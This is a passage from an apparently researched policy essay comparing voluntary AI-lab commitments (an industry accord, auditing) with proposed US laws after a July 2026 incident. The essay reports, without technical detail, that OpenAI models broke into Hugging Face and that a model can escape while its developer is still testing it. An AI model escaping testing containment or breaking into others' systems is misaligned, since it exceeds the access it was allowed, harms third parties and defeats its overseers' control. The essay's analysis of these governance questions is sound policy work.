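| Anthropic's delay | No | Nobody outside the company | Reputation | At least six weeks |

Most of the pledges that are easiest to enforce, on paper or in practice, began before the incident. Those made afterwards rely mainly on reputation. This roughly fits the earlier cases, because companies can issue statements within days of a scare, but a means of enforcement takes longer to build.

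US law already forbids companies to deceive consumers or investors, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor could face a lawsuit as well as damage to its reputation. The law does little about a narrow audit that a company describes accurately, or about a company that withdraws from its commitments.

A promise is also better evidence of a company's intentions when it requires some sacrifice, because a promise that requires none is equally attractive to companies that don't mean it. Anthropic's delay is therefore stronger evidence than its signature on the accord, although nobody can hold the company to either.

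### The case for promises

The most obvious advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, and its first deadlines fall three months after that. A law would have taken longer, and because developers replace their models every few months, a rule can be out of date before it takes effect.

No one yet knows what a good AI audit looks like. If Congress had written one method into law in the summer of 2026, it might have chosen a review of written policies, which would have missed the open internet connections at Irregular. Six companies trying different auditors could learn which methods find real faults, if they share the results. Desai reports, for instance, that the largest accounting body in the US and the insurer AIUC have begun to offer an assessment that combines a conventional audit with quarterly technical tests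 of AI agents.

Kwon and Johnson's result for hospitals under a legal mandate is consistent with this. Promises can also become more binding over time. The accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its terms into law, and California's law began by making companies' existing documents enforceable.

The Trump administration prefers, on principle, to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vice President JD Vance praised this approach when the accord came out (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

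### The case for law

The accord applies only to the companies that joined it, which leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, smaller American developers and every Chinese developer. Competition gives the members a reason to leave, and OpenAI's clause about rivals shows that companies have already planned for that. A law removes part of the problem by applying to all competitors in the same market, but it does not cover foreign developers that do no business there.

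Those at risk also have no say in the commitments. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer of OpenAI's test programme, so it could not have negotiated better safeguards.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, argued in June that voluntary frameworks are not enough and that the government must have the power to block the release of models that threaten national security, according to China's state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The administration's use of export controls that month suggests that it already had some power of that kind, but it had no published standard for using it. A statute could therefore also protect developers by setting out in advance what would get a model blocked and allowing them to challenge the decision.

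Some developers say they want a law. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in early June, before its models broke into Hugging Face. It proposed building the rules partly on state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A single federal law would spare a company from having to satisfy many states, and a company that helps write it can shape it to suit itself. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft bill at about the same time.

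Congress had three major AI proposals before it by early December, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
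|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable when models harm third parties in unintended ways, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing what happened in July. Its evaluators would work for the government, so a company could not end their contract after a bad report. This would address the concern about retaliation raised in the letter. Liability would give OpenAI a financial reason to protect companies like Hugging Face. But most of the measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed the act in January 2027, the voluntary commitments would be the main safeguard until the middle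 of 2028.

Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, misses the same risk as the administration's testing framework, because a model can escape while its developer is still testing it. A law can also bind companies as weakly as a promise does if they write the standards it enforces. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on what OpenAI had meant by its own words, and an auditor who arrives in January to check a company against its own minimum standards may also have to work out what the company meant.
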